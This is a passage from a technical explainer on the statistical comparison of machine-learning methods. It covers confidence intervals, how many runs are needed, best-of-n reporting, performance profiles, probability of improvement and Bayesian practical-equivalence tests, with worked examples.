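One method may be reliably better than another even when their confidence intervals overlap, so Agarwal and colleagues advise computing an interval for the difference between the scores. They also recommend intervals over significance tests, partly because with enough runs even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant.

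These intervals assume that the runs are independent. Cross-validation breaks that assumption because it divides a dataset into several parts and tests on each part after training on the others, so the training sets overlap. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) checked the usual 95% intervals for five-part cross-validation on more than 1,700 datasets. Only 55% of the intervals contained the reference score, which was measured on a large set of data kept aside. Using the standard deviation of the five scores without dividing it by √5 raised that share to about 87%.

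### How many runs are enough

A bootstrap interval can be unreliable if there are too few runs to resample. Agarwal and colleagues tested this with 200 runs of one agent on each game of Atari 100k. They repeatedly drew a small number of runs, computed a 95% interval, and checked whether it contained the value computed from all 200. With three runs per game, the intervals were too narrow and missed that value more than 5% of the time. With ten, they contained it about 95% of the time, for both the median and the IQM.

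Three runs are too few because resampling can't produce a result that never occurred. If B fails on D1 one time in five, three runs will include no failure 51% of the time (0.8³). Every resample would then have B scoring 0.95 on D1. With ten runs, the chance of seeing no failure drops to 11%. Resampling also understates ordinary variation when there are few scores. The bootstrap's standard error for the mean score on one dataset is typically about 18% too small with three runs and about 5% too small with ten.

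Ten runs per game were enough partly because Atari 100k has 26 games, which gives 260 scores. Ten runs on a single dataset provide much less information, and Agarwal and colleagues consider the bootstrap less useful in that case.

An interval can also be accurate but too wide to show whether one agent is better than another. Agarwal and colleagues found that they needed about 50 to 100 runs per game to estimate an agent's median score on Atari 100k precisely, because the median depends directly on only the two middle games. To see how large a difference the median could detect, they compared an agent with a copy of itself whose scores they had raised artificially. They needed 25 runs per game to establish a 25% improvement and 100 to establish a 10% improvement. When they left the scores unchanged, the medians from two sets of 100 runs could still differ by 20%.

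Few researchers have enough compute for that many runs. The standard error of a mean shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving the error takes four times as many runs. A summary that varies less, such as the interquartile mean (IQM), can often give an equally narrow interval with fewer runs. With only three to five runs, researchers can still publish every score and avoid claims about small differences.

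How many runs are needed also depends on the question. A researcher who wants to know how often a method fails needs enough runs to observe failures. If 1% of runs fail, there is a 37% chance that a set of 100 runs will include no failures.

### Reporting the best of several runs

Some papers report only the best run. If one run succeeds with probability p, all n runs fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so:

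probability that the best of n runs succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Chance that one run succeeds | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| 0.40 (B on D3) | 0.92 | 0.99 | above 0.99 |

In their version of SRBench, Aldeia and colleagues run each method with thirty seeds per dataset and keep the best result. A method that succeeds in only one run out of ten has about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in thirty independent runs, so it looks almost perfect. The best run is a fair measure for users who would also train thirty times and could recognize the best result, but anyone who trains once has only a 10% chance of success.

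Bajgar and colleagues object that the best result tends to improve with the number of attempts, which papers often leave out. Two teams testing the same method would then report different scores simply because one had more computing power. Bajgar and colleagues propose reporting the expected best of n runs, with the same n for every method. The researcher completes m runs, where m is at least n, and ranks them from worst to best by their score on validation data, which is separate from the test data. If x(j) is the test score of the run in position j:

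expected best of n = sum over j from 1 to m of [(j/m)^n − ((j − 1)/m)^n] × x(j)

The expression in square brackets is the probability that run j is the best of n runs drawn at random, with replacement, from the m completed ones. For B on D3, assuming that the validation scores rank the runs in the same order as the test scores, the expected best is 0.42 for one run, 0.61 for two and 0.84 for five. The formula tends to underestimate the expected best because the same run can be drawn more than once, but the error shrinks as more runs are completed. If a method succeeds on 40% of its runs, the best of five succeeds 92% of the time, but estimates based on five completed runs average only 81%.

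The value of n should match the number of times users would train the model. Bajgar and colleagues chose five because their reading-comprehension model took about two hours to train, so someone could repeat the procedure overnight. They acknowledge that researchers could pick whichever n favors their method. Publishing the results of all the runs lets readers calculate the figure for other values of n.

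Extra runs help a user more when validation scores identify the better ones. When Bajgar and colleagues varied their model's hyperparameters at random, validation and test scores had a rank correlation of 0.83. The expected test accuracy of the selected model rose from 61.3% with one run to 63.3% with five and 63.5% with twenty. With fixed hyperparameters, the correlation was only 0.10 for one model and 0.18 for another, so picking the best of several seeds would have gained little.

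Researchers who select the best seed by its test score get an inflated result instead, because they reward runs that happened to suit the test data. Roth measured this inflation in classification on tabular data. His metric was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. His experiments disagree about the size of the effect:

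| Experiment | Increase in AUC from reporting the best of ten seeds |
|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0.045 |
| Experiment with 5 to 100 seeds, random forests | 0.016 |
| Same experiment, logistic regression | 0.000 |
| Experiment on dataset size, 2,000 rows | 0.059 |
| Experiment on dataset size, 5,000 rows | 0.007 |

Logistic regression shows no inflation because it gives the same result with every seed. Random forests, which average many randomly built decision trees, do vary, and their inflation grew slowly from 0.012 with five seeds to 0.026 with 100. The paper doesn't explain why its main figure is nearly three times the one for random forests. In a separate check in the same paper, the median standard deviation between seeds was 0.0027 for random forests, which suggests an even smaller effect on a typical dataset. If the results follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs is expected to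 lie 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which would be an increase of about 0.004.

Roth concludes that the inflation has effectively vanished by 5,000 rows because scores on larger datasets are less noisy, but the noise reduction he expects would account for only part of the drop. If noise shrinks with the square root of the number of rows, an increase of 0.059 at 2,000 rows should fall to about 0.037 at 5,000, but he measured 0.007. The datasets also changed, from 239 at 2,000 rows to 152 larger ones at 5,000, which may explain part of the drop. Roth had not released the raw results when he published the paper, so others could not yet check this. His experiments consistently show that picking the best seed by test score inflates the results of methods that depend on the seed, but 0.045 is not a reliable correction for other people's results.

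## Plotting the probability of reaching each performance level

A researcher who has all twenty of B's scores can plot a performance profile instead of reporting only the average or the best run. The profile is a curve that shows, for each performance level, the fraction of runs or datasets that reach it. The term is used for two different plots. Ratio profiles compare each method with the best method on the same problem, while score distributions compare each run with a fixed score.

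### Ratio profiles

Dolan and Moré introduced the ratio profile in 2002 to compare the speed of optimization programs, or solvers. If t(p, s) is the time that solver s takes on problem p:

r(p, s) = t(p, s) / (shortest time that any solver takes on p)

profile(s, f) = (number of problems with r(p, s) ≤ f) / (number of problems)

A solver that takes twice as long as the fastest one has a ratio of 2. The curve rises as the factor f grows. Its height at f = 1 is the share of problems on which the solver is fastest. Its height where it flattens on the right is the share of problems the solver can solve at all. A failure counts as an unsolved problem at every factor, so the researcher doesn't have to drop the problem or invent a penalty.

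Dolan and Moré plotted the performance of four solvers on 44 problems. LOQO was the fastest on about 61% of them. MINOS was fastest on fewer problems, but it solved three quarters of them within a factor of 4.3 of the best time, while LOQO needed a factor of 13.9. SNOPT was also fastest on fewer problems than LOQO, but it solved over 90% of them when allowed more than 40 times the best time. Each of these three solvers had the highest curve over some range of factors, which a single average time would have hidden. In a profile of n problems, changing the result on one problem moves a solver's curve by at most 1/n.

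*Best Practices for Comparing Optimization Algorithms* (Beiranvand, Hare and Lucet, 2017) traces similar plots back to 1978 and calls ratio profiles a gold standard in optimization. Machine-learning researchers use them too. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) introduced AlgoPerf, a benchmark that measures how long a training algorithm takes to bring a neural network to a target performance. Each combination of network, dataset and target is a workload, and the ratio profile shows the share of workloads that an algorithm completes within a given multiple of the best time.

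### Score distributions

Agarwal and colleagues recommend a plot that doesn't involve the best method. It shows the share of a method's runs that score above a level τ. With D datasets and S seeds:

F(m, τ) = (number of runs of m with x(m, d, s) > τ) / (D × S)

This curve falls as the level rises, and a higher curve is better.

| | Ratio profile | Score distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal axis | Multiple of the best method's time or other cost | Score on a common scale |
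| Height of the curve | Share of problems solved within that multiple | Share of runs above that score |
| Direction | Rises from left to right | Falls from left to right |
| Effect of adding another method | Can change every curve | None, unless the score scale depends on the other methods |

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* counts runs at or above the level instead of only those above it. The choice matters only where a run scores exactly that level. At 0.70, A's curve is 1 under "at least" and 0 under "above". The figures below use "at least".

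### Reading the example

| Level | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.05 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 |
| At least 0.20 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| At least 0.50 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| At least 0.80 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| At least 0.92 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| At least 0.97 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

A's curve stays at 1 up to 0.70 and then drops straight to 0. B's curve drops to 0.75 by 0.10. It stays flat from there to 0.90 because no run scored in that range, and then falls again. C's curve drops to 0.25 just after 0.30 and stays there until 0.99.

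A and B have the same mean, but the better choice depends on what the user needs. Someone who needs an R² of at least 0.5 every time should choose A, because B falls below that level in one run out of four. B is better for someone who needs 0.8, which A never reaches, and can tolerate some failures, perhaps because a bad formula is easy to spot and discard.

The curves also show most of the usual summaries. A curve crosses a height of 0.5 at the median run's score, which is 0.70 for A, 0.90 for B and 0.30 for C. This median pools the runs of all datasets, so B's differs from its median of dataset means, 0.74. The interquartile mean (IQM) is the average level of the curve between heights 0.25 and 0.75. B's curve is at 0.90 throughout that range, so its IQM is 0.90. The optimality gap is the area above the curve and to the left of the target. For B and a target of 0.70, this is 0.10 × 0.10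 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.16.

Crashed runs are easier to handle in this plot than in a mean. If B's two scores of 0 were crashes, they would fall below every positive level whether the researcher recorded them as 0 or as −10. The researcher only has to count them among the twenty runs.

When two curves cross, the better method depends on the performance level. Agarwal and colleagues found a crossing between IQN and Rainbow, two agents trained at length on 55 Atari games. Rainbow had the larger share of runs above any level below 2, and IQN had the larger share from 2 upwards. An average human scores 1, so Rainbow is the better choice for matching human players as often as possible, and IQN is better for scoring far above them. The curves of two other agents, DreamerV2 and M-IQN, crossed several times below a level of 8.

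### When one curve lies above another

If one method's curve is never below another's and is higher at some level, the first method stochastically dominates the second. Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues (2022) explain in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* that any user who always values higher scores more will then assign at least as high an average value to the first method's scores as to the second's. This holds however the user weighs a small improvement against a large one.

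When two curves cross, users can reasonably disagree about which method is better. If a run is worth 1 when it reaches 0.5 and 0 otherwise, A's average value is 1 and B's is 0.75. If the threshold is 0.8 instead, A's average value falls to 0 and B's stays at 0.75. No method in the example dominates any other, and C, despite its low mean, is more likely than B to reach levels above 0.90.

Agarwal and colleagues report that dominance is rare in reinforcement-learning benchmarks with many tasks, so most comparisons need further figures. Jansen and colleagues extend dominance to several criteria at once, such as accuracy and model size, and treat some methods as incomparable rather than rank them by an aggregate.

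That answer may not help someone who has to pick a method. Jansen and colleagues can rank more pairs by also using information about the size of differences, where the scale makes those sizes meaningful. But if users agreed that equal differences in R² always matter equally, the comparison would depend only on the mean, and A and B would tie again.

A method can also dominate another without winning on every dataset. A method that scores 0.8 on one dataset and 0.4 on another dominates a method that scores 0.3 and 0.7, although it loses on the second dataset. The same is true of ratio profiles. Dolan and Moré found that, on a larger set of problems, LOQO's curve lay above all the others at every factor, but LOQO was the fastest solver on only about 58% of the problems.

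### The area under the curve

For a score distribution, the area under the profile is just another form of the mean, though it is an obvious candidate for the many researchers who want a single number.

Consider a single run with a score x between 0 and 1. Its curve has a height of 1 up to x and 0 beyond it, which makes a rectangle of area x. The profile of n runs is the average of n such curves, so its area is the average of the scores. Scores below 0 add nothing, and scores above 1 add only 1:

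area from 0 to 1 = [clip(x1) + … + clip(xn)] / n, where clip(x) = min(max(x, 0), 1)

For the example:

- A: 0.70 × 1 = 0.70
- B: 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.70
- C: 0.30 × 1 + 0.69 × 0.25 = 0.4725

A and B tie again at 0.70, so ranking methods by area loses the information the plot added. One benefit of clipping is that B's area would stay at 0.70 if one of its failed runs had scored −10 instead of 0, whereas its plain mean would fall.

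Measuring the area over only part of the range can break the tie in either direction. Between 0 and 0.5, A's area is 0.50 and B's is 0.39. Between 0.5 and 1, A's is 0.20 and B's is 0.31. The choice of window therefore needs to be justified, as does the target of an optimality gap. In *A note on using performance and data profiles for training algorithms*, Porcelli and Toint (2017) tuned an optimization program's settings to maximize the area under its profile within a chosen window. A window of small computing budgets improved the program's results at those budgets, as intended, but a window of large budgets did not make the program more reliable.

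AlgoPerf ranks training algorithms by the area under the ratio profile between factors 1 and 4, divided by 3 so that the highest possible score is 1. By the same reasoning as above, this is also an average. A workload with ratio r contributes (4 − r)/3, or nothing if r exceeds 4:

| Time on a workload | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Equal to the best | 1 |
| Twice the best | 0.67 |
| Three times the best | 0.33 |
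| Four times the best or more, or target not reached | 0 |

*Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* concedes that the limit of 4 is somewhat arbitrary, but argues that people would prefer a specialized algorithm if it were four times faster.

This score rewards algorithms that are close to the best on many workloads. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the first AlgoPerf competition. In the division that allowed tuning for each workload, the winner was fastest on only two of eight workloads. Ranked by average speed-up, CASPR Adaptive came third, although it had a valid time on only four of the eight. The penalty for failure was mild, because the speed-up calculation treated each failure as if the algorithm had reached the target just after the time limit. An area can therefore be a sensible way to rank methods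 if readers know what it rewards.

### Combining seeds before plotting

A profile shows variation between runs only if the researcher plots the individual runs. Many researchers first combine the scores from each dataset's seeds into one number, which leaves four points for B instead of twenty. B's curve then depends on how they combine the scores.

| What the researcher plots for B | At least 0.5 | At least 0.8 | Area |
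|---|---|---|---|
| All twenty runs | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Mean of each dataset's seeds | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Median of each dataset's seeds | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.7125 |
| Highest of the five per-seed curves at each level | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.7125 |
| Best run on each dataset | 1 | 1 | 0.9125 |

A's curve is the same in every case because its runs are identical.

Averaging each dataset's seeds before plotting preserves the area under the curve but changes its shape. Three quarters of B's runs reach 0.8, but only one of its four dataset means does (0.42, 0.72, 0.76 and 0.90). As a result, B appears to get middling results often, though none of its runs were middling.

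Agarwal and colleagues also object that such a curve is biased when there are few runs. Suppose again that B can only get its five recorded scores on each dataset. The expected share of dataset means that reach 0.8 is 0.75 with one seed per dataset, about 0.42 with five, and 0.25 with unlimited seeds. The curve for individual runs averages 0.75 at that level with any number of seeds. A single freak result can also move this curve by only one twentieth, but it can move the curve of dataset means by a quarter by changing one dataset's mean.

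Plotting only the best of five runs on each dataset makes B appear certain to reach 0.90, but it doesn't show how likely a single run is to reach that level.

Drawing one curve per seed and keeping the highest point at each level has little to recommend it, because the same twenty scores can give very different areas depending on how the seeds are numbered. The numbering is arbitrary, since seed 1 on D1 has nothing to do with seed 1 on D3. For B, the curves of seeds 1, 2 and 3 are identical and lie on or above the other two everywhere, so the result is their area of 0.7125. If B's two good runs on D3 had come from seeds 1 and 2 instead of 4 and 5, the curve for seed 1 would have combined four good runs, and the area would have been 0.9125.

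AlgoPerf takes the median time of five repetitions before it computes the profile, so an algorithm gets credit for a workload only if it reaches the target at least three times. In the 2025 results, only one of the eleven entries in the tuned division did so for the image classifier ResNet-50. Three others reached the target at least once, but they count the same in the profile as algorithms that never reached it. Kasimbeg and colleagues defend the median because it protects the ranking against lucky runs. That is a good reason to use it for a leaderboard, but a user who can restart training would also want to know about the occasional successes.

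### Confidence bands

A profile changes when someone repeats the runs, so Agarwal and colleagues use the stratified bootstrap to add a shaded band around each curve. They recompute the whole curve for each resample and shade the middle 95% of the resampled heights at every performance level.

B's curve has a height of 0.75 at a level of 0.5, with a band from 0.60 to 0.90. A's band has no width there because all of its runs score 0.70, and C's has none because all of its seeds give the same result on each dataset. With five seeds on four datasets, the share of B's runs that reach this level is quite uncertain, but even the top of its band is below A's height of 1.

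The bands are pointwise, so the 95% applies to each level separately. The chance that the whole true curve lies inside the band is lower, because the curve could fall outside it at any of many levels. A small gap between two bands at one level is therefore weak evidence of a difference if the researcher chose that level after seeing the plot.

Published bands also help people who repeat an experiment. Coakley and Gundersen argue that the goal should be to reproduce the distribution of results instead of a single figure. A new run of B that scores 0 would look like a failed replication of "0.70", but the profile shows that such a score is to be expected.

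### How rivals and targets change a ratio profile

Because a ratio profile measures every method against the best one, adding or removing a method can change the curves of all the others. *A Note on Performance Profiles for Benchmarking Software* (Gould and Scott, 2016) shows this with three invented solvers. The table gives Solver B's and Solver C's results as multiples of the best result on each problem, first with Solver A in the comparison and then without it.

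| Problem | Solver B, with A | Solver C, with A | Solver B, without A | Solver C, without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 10 | 1 | 4 |

These solvers are unrelated to methods A, B and C in the running example. With all three in the plot, Solver C is the fastest on 20% of the problems and Solver B on none. Solver C is within a factor of 2 of the best time on 60% of the problems, and Solver B on 40%. Removing Solver A reverses this ranking, even though the other two solvers' times stay the same. Solver B is then the fastest on 60% of the problems and Solver C on 40%, and Solver B is within a factor of 2 of the best time on 100%, compared with 60% for Solver C. On problems 4 and 5, Solver B takes a quarter of Solver C's time, but Solver A is so much faster that both look slow in comparison.

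The same thing happened in a real comparison on 207 problems. For factors up to 5, the curve for the solver mi35 lay below those for ma97 and diag, so mi35 looked like the worst of the three. With ma97 removed, mi35 beat diag at every factor up to 10. Gould and Scott conclude that a ratio profile reliably shows how each solver compares with the best one, but not how the others compare with each other. To find the runner-up, they remove the leading solver and redraw the plot, repeating this until two solvers are left.

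In AlgoPerf, an algorithm can reach a target within the time limit and still receive no credit if a rival is much faster. CASPR Adaptive reached the target for predicting the properties of molecules in 12% of the time limit. Amos needed 60%, five times as long, and received no credit. Because scores depend on the competing algorithms, scores from different years are not comparable. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* therefore recommends publishing the raw times, which others can use to draw new profiles or measure progress. The choice of workloads mattered less in the 2025 competition. When Kasimbeg and colleagues left out one workload at a time, the winners stayed the same in all but one case.

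Data profiles avoid the comparison with the best solver. As Beiranvand and colleagues explain, Jorge Moré and Stefan Wild proposed them in 2009 for optimization problems in which a solver can only evaluate a function and has no formula for its slope. A data profile gives the share of problems that a solver completes within a fixed budget:

data profile(s, k) = share of problems that s solves within k × (n + 1) function evaluations

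Here n is the number of variables in the problem, and n + 1 evaluations are enough for one simple estimate of the slope. Adding another solver doesn't change the existing curves, as long as the definition of "solved" doesn't depend on the best result any solver found. To compare the quality of solvers' answers when they all get the same budget, Beiranvand and colleagues suggest accuracy profiles, which plot the share of problems solved to a given number of correct digits and are closely related to the score distribution.

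Both ratio and data profiles still depend on where the researcher sets the target, because a method that narrowly misses it counts as a complete failure. Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues tested this in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026), using a newer version of AlgoPerf with nine workloads and 13 algorithms. Each algorithm had to use the same settings on every workload. The winner reached the target on only six workloads. One version of Muon, a recent training algorithm, ranked sixth but rose to first when the researchers made every target 12% easier.

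Making targets easier by the same percentage helps more on some workloads than on others. With targets 10% easier, a baseline algorithm needed only about 5% of its usual time to reach the target for predicting ad clicks, but about 75% for language modeling. Kasimbeg and colleagues also found that the algorithms' scores changed less than their ranks. Still, readers who saw only the official ranking wouldn't have known that Muon came close to the target on several workloads. Drawing the profile for two or three targets would reveal such cases.

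### What the plotted probability means

B's height of 0.75 at a level of 0.8 means that B has a 75% chance of reaching that level if we pick one of these four datasets at random, each with equal probability, and then pick one of B's five recorded runs on it. The next user's chance may differ. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* defines its probabilities in the same way, for a workload drawn at random from the benchmark.

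Dolan and Moré warn against careless claims about problems outside the test set. Maher, Ralphs and Shinano (2021), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of (Parallel) Branch-and-bound Algorithms*, describe the ideal curve as one that covers every problem of a given type. In practice, researchers can plot the curve only from a small selection of problems, usually weighted equally, and Maher et al. call the result "a rough approximation at best".

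C's curve, for example, has a height of 0.25 above 0.30 only because the benchmark includes D3. If a quarter of all datasets in the field resembled D3 and the rest resembled the other three, a benchmark of four randomly chosen datasets would contain none like D3 about 32% of the time (0.75⁴). C's curve would then be zero above 0.30. The bootstrap band doesn't reflect this uncertainty because it keeps the datasets fixed. Jansen and colleagues address it with a statistical test that treats the datasets as a random sample.

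Pooling also hides which datasets a method fails on. B reaches 0.8 in 80% of its runs on D1, 80% on D2, 40% on D3 and 100% on D4, and 0.75 is the average of these four figures. Readers who know what kind of data they have can weight the figures to match. If half of a reader's datasets resemble D3 and the rest are split evenly among D1, D2 and D4, B's chance of reaching 0.8 is about 0.63 and C's is 0.50. If all of them resemble D3, B's chance is 0.40 and C's is 1.

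Two methods can have identical curves but need different remedies. One might always fail on the same quarter of the datasets, while the other fails in a quarter of its runs on every dataset. Retraining with a new seed would often fix the second method's failures but never the first's. Tschalzev and colleagues therefore measure failures separately for each dataset, and count a method as failing on a dataset when it does significantly worse than a typical competitor.

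A researcher with dozens of runs per dataset can draw a separate profile for each dataset or group of similar datasets. If there are only five runs per dataset, a single dataset's curve has at most five steps, and printing the five scores takes less space.

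## Stating the probability that one method beats another

A performance profile describes each method separately. Someone choosing between A and B may just want to know how likely a run of B is to beat a run of A. The probability of improvement expresses this as a single number.

### Counting wins between runs

Agarwal and colleagues compare every run of one method with every run of the other on the same dataset, and then average over datasets. If X has N runs on dataset d and Y has K:

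P(X beats Y on d) = (pairs in which X scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / (N × K)

P(X beats Y) = [P(X beats Y on 1) + … + P(X beats Y on D)] / D

On D1, all of A's runs score 0.70 and four of B's five runs score 0.95, so B wins 20 of the 25 pairs.

| | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B beats A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.75 |
| A beats C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| B beats C | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 1 | 0.65 |

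B beats A with probability 0.75, although both have a mean of 0.70. Like a win rate, this probability of improvement doesn't depend on the size of wins and losses. It would still be 0.75 if B's bad runs had scored −10, or if its good runs had scored only 0.71.

A report should therefore also give the size of the difference. *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning* (2026), for example, reports the average relative improvement alongside Elo ratings, which depend only on wins.

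Counting tiny differences as full wins can also mislead. Evaluma's *Ranking Models by Head-to-Head Dominance* gives an invented example with four models and seven datasets. The model with the highest mean loses to each of the others on five datasets, but the model with the lowest mean beats it on those five by at most 0.033. If differences of up to 0.05 count as ties, the highest-mean model's win rate against the lowest-mean model rises from 0.29 to 0.64.

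Reports should also state how they count exact ties. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) normally counts a tie as half a win, but counts it as a full win when it calculates the probability of matching or exceeding a rival. Counting ties as full wins would give two methods that always tie a probability of 1 each, instead of 0.5.

An average win probability near 0.5 can hide cases where one method consistently beats the other. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) compares two language models on the 80 prompts of MT-Bench, a test for chat models. In a single run, one model won on 41 prompts, so the two looked interchangeable. But that model's estimated probability of winning was above 0.75 on 23 prompts, and the other model's was above 0.75 on about 20 others. Neither won consistently on the rest.

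### How likely published improvements were

Agarwal and colleagues applied the measure to Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels that tests whether agents can handle new situations. They compared pairs of algorithms where researchers had claimed that one improved on the other, using ten runs per game. Several of the claimed improvements were only 50 to 70% likely. UCB-DrAC, which automatically chooses how to alter the training images, had only a 40 to 50% chance of improving on PLR, which selects the levels to replay.

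Papers on Procgen usually reported mean scores relative to PPO, a standard algorithm that most newer algorithms build on. A few games dominate those means. The probability of improvement, like ranks, avoids this problem because it compares runs only within each game.

A 60% probability of improvement means that a run of the new method beats a run of the old one about 60% of the time, not that there is a 40% chance that the improvement isn't real. Suppose a method raises the mean score by a tenth of the standard deviation between runs, and the results are normally distributed. A run of the new method then beats a run of the old one about 53% of the time. Doing more runs makes it more certain that this small difference exists, but doesn't change that percentage. For UCB-DrAC, the estimate was about 50%, which doesn't support a claim that it usually beats PLR.

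### A threshold for claiming an improvement

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* proposes a rule for deciding whether one method is better than another on a dataset:

1. Randomize as many sources of variation as possible, including the data split.
2. Pair the runs, using the same split and seeds for both methods wherever possible.
3. Compute the share of pairs that the new method wins.
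4. Resample the pairs with the bootstrap to get a 95% interval for that share.
5. Conclude that the new method is better only if the lower end of the interval is above 0.5 and the upper end is above a threshold chosen in advance. The paper recommends 0.75.

The lower end is used to screen out differences that could be due to chance, and the threshold is meant to exclude advantages too small to matter. The paper lets each research community set the threshold by its own standards, but recommends 0.75 because that value separated random fluctuations well from improvements of the size researchers publish. It tested this in five case studies covering images, text and the binding of protein fragments.

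A threshold of 0.75 is also affordable. If the researcher accepts a 5% risk of a false claim and a 5% risk of missing an improvement, the number of runs needed for each method is:

N ≥ [3.29 / (√6 × (threshold − 0.5))]²

| Threshold | Runs of each method |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 29 |
| 0.60 | 181 |
| 0.55 | 722 |

Only the upper end of the interval has to exceed the 0.75 threshold, so an estimate of 0.64 with an interval from 0.52 to 0.76 would pass. Passing shows that the data are compatible with a probability above 0.75, but it does not establish that the probability is that high.

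The paper compared the rule's error rates with those of two common alternatives, using simulated results with the amounts of variation found in the case studies. "Missed improvements" are cases where the true probability of winning was above 0.75 but the criterion didn't detect a difference.

| Criterion | False claims | Missed improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Better score in one run of each method | about 10% | about 75% |
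| Better average over 50 runs by a fixed margin | under 5% | about 90% |
| Probability of winning, 50 runs | about 5% | about 30% |

The averages did badly because the paper required a margin of about two standard deviations, chosen to match the average published improvement. If results follow bell curves of equal width, a method with that lead wins about 92% of pairs. This is a much stricter standard than 0.75, so the table doesn't show that averaging itself is a poor way to detect improvements.

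The rule also worked reasonably well when the researchers searched for hyperparameters only once instead of before every run, which cut the computing time for 100 runs from 1,070 hours to 21.

Pairing makes small differences easier to detect, but it can also change the probability. Suppose a method scores 0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80 on five data splits, and a new method scores 0.01 higher on each. The new method wins all five paired comparisons. If each of its runs is compared with every run of the old method, as in Agarwal and colleagues' formula, it wins only 15 of 25. The paired figure is more useful to someone choosing a method for a given split, so reports should state whether their probability is paired.

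In the running example, B wins four of five pairs on D1, but the bootstrap interval runs from 0.40 to 1, so B doesn't pass. Agarwal and colleagues apply the same criterion to the average over datasets. B's average is 0.75, with an interval from 0.60 to 0.90, so B passes even though its mean is no higher than A's.

Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, instead tests whether the expected difference in score is positive. The protocol combines a paired bootstrap with a permutation test, which checks how often a difference could arise by chance, and is meant for small gains measured with only a few seeds. The estimated difference between B and A is zero, so it would give no reason to prefer B. The expected difference matters more if every run counts, while someone who can discard bad runs has reason to give more weight to the probability of winning.

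The rule also doesn't apply to models that are only available through a company's interface, because researchers can't retrain them. When researchers compare many methods, some will pass by luck. The paper suggests raising the threshold in that case, but concedes that the correction becomes very strict and that choosing a winner among hundreds of entries is partly arbitrary.

### A new seed or a new dataset

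B's 0.75 chance of beating A, like its performance profile, applies to new runs on the four datasets tested, not to a fifth dataset. To estimate what would happen with a different set of tasks, Agarwal and colleagues describe a bootstrap that resamples the datasets as well as the runs. On the 55 Atari games, this gave much wider intervals for the agents' aggregate scores than resampling only the runs. For B against A, the interval widens from 0.60–0.90 to 0.45–1, which includes 0.5, so the evidence that B usually beats A on these datasets doesn't show that it would usually do so on others. Even this interval is valid only if the four datasets are a random sample of those a user might have.

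*Who is the Winning Algorithm?* estimates the probability that each method will come first on a future dataset. It points out that a statistically significant difference on the datasets already tested doesn't necessarily predict the next winner. The simplest estimate is the share of datasets that each method has won. Judged by mean score on each dataset, B has won three of the four, C one and A none, so the estimates are 0.75 for B, 0.25 for C and 0 for A.

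With so few datasets, A's zero is hard to believe, so the paper also gives some weight to other places. One version uses only first and second places, and with n datasets gives second places a weight of 1/(2n + 2). With four datasets, that is 0.1:

| | First places | Second places | Estimated chance of winning the next dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 0.1 × 4/4 = 0.10 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 0.9 × 3/4 = 0.675 |
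| C | 1 | 0 | 0.9 × 1/4 = 0.225 |

The extra weight helps if methods that often come second also sometimes win, but it does harm if a method always comes second, which is unlikely in practice according to the paper. Method A came second on all four datasets, but four are too few to show whether it would keep doing so.

### Bayesian comparison and practical equivalence

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two methods were really equal. People often misread it as the probability that they are equal. In *Time for a Change*, Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016) argue that researchers should calculate the probabilities they actually want. Their Bayesian approach starts with a range of plausible differences between two methods, called the prior, and updates it with the results to get the posterior.

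The researcher also chooses a region of practical equivalence, the range of differences too small to matter. For classifiers, Benavoli and colleagues suggest an accuracy difference of less than one percentage point either way. The posterior then gives three probabilities: that the first method is better by more than this margin, that the second is, and that the two are practically equivalent.

One Bayesian analysis compared naive Bayes, a simple classifier, with a refinement of it called AODE. On a dataset about stored squash, the posterior probability was 78.8% that AODE was better by more than a point, 12.6% that naive Bayes was better by more than a point, and 8.6% that the two were practically equal.

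The hepatitis dataset shows why the region of practical equivalence matters. With 15 test results, the p-value was 0.077, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. With all 100, it was 0.048, so the difference became statistically significant, although it was only 0.2 percentage points. The Bayesian analysis put the probability of practical equivalence at essentially 100%.

A large p-value doesn't show that methods are equal either, because there may be too little data. Benavoli and colleagues compared five classifiers in pairs on 54 datasets, for 540 comparisons. They drew a conclusion only when one of the three probabilities exceeded 95%.

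| Result of the significance test | Practically different | Practically equal | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant (199) | 142 | 6 | 51 |
| Not significant (341) | 0 | 74 | 267 |

Much of this advantage comes from the region rather than from Bayesian statistics. With the prior they chose for single datasets, the probability that one method is better matches the corresponding p-value numerically, although the two mean different things. Researchers can also use conventional tests to check whether a difference lies within a chosen margin.

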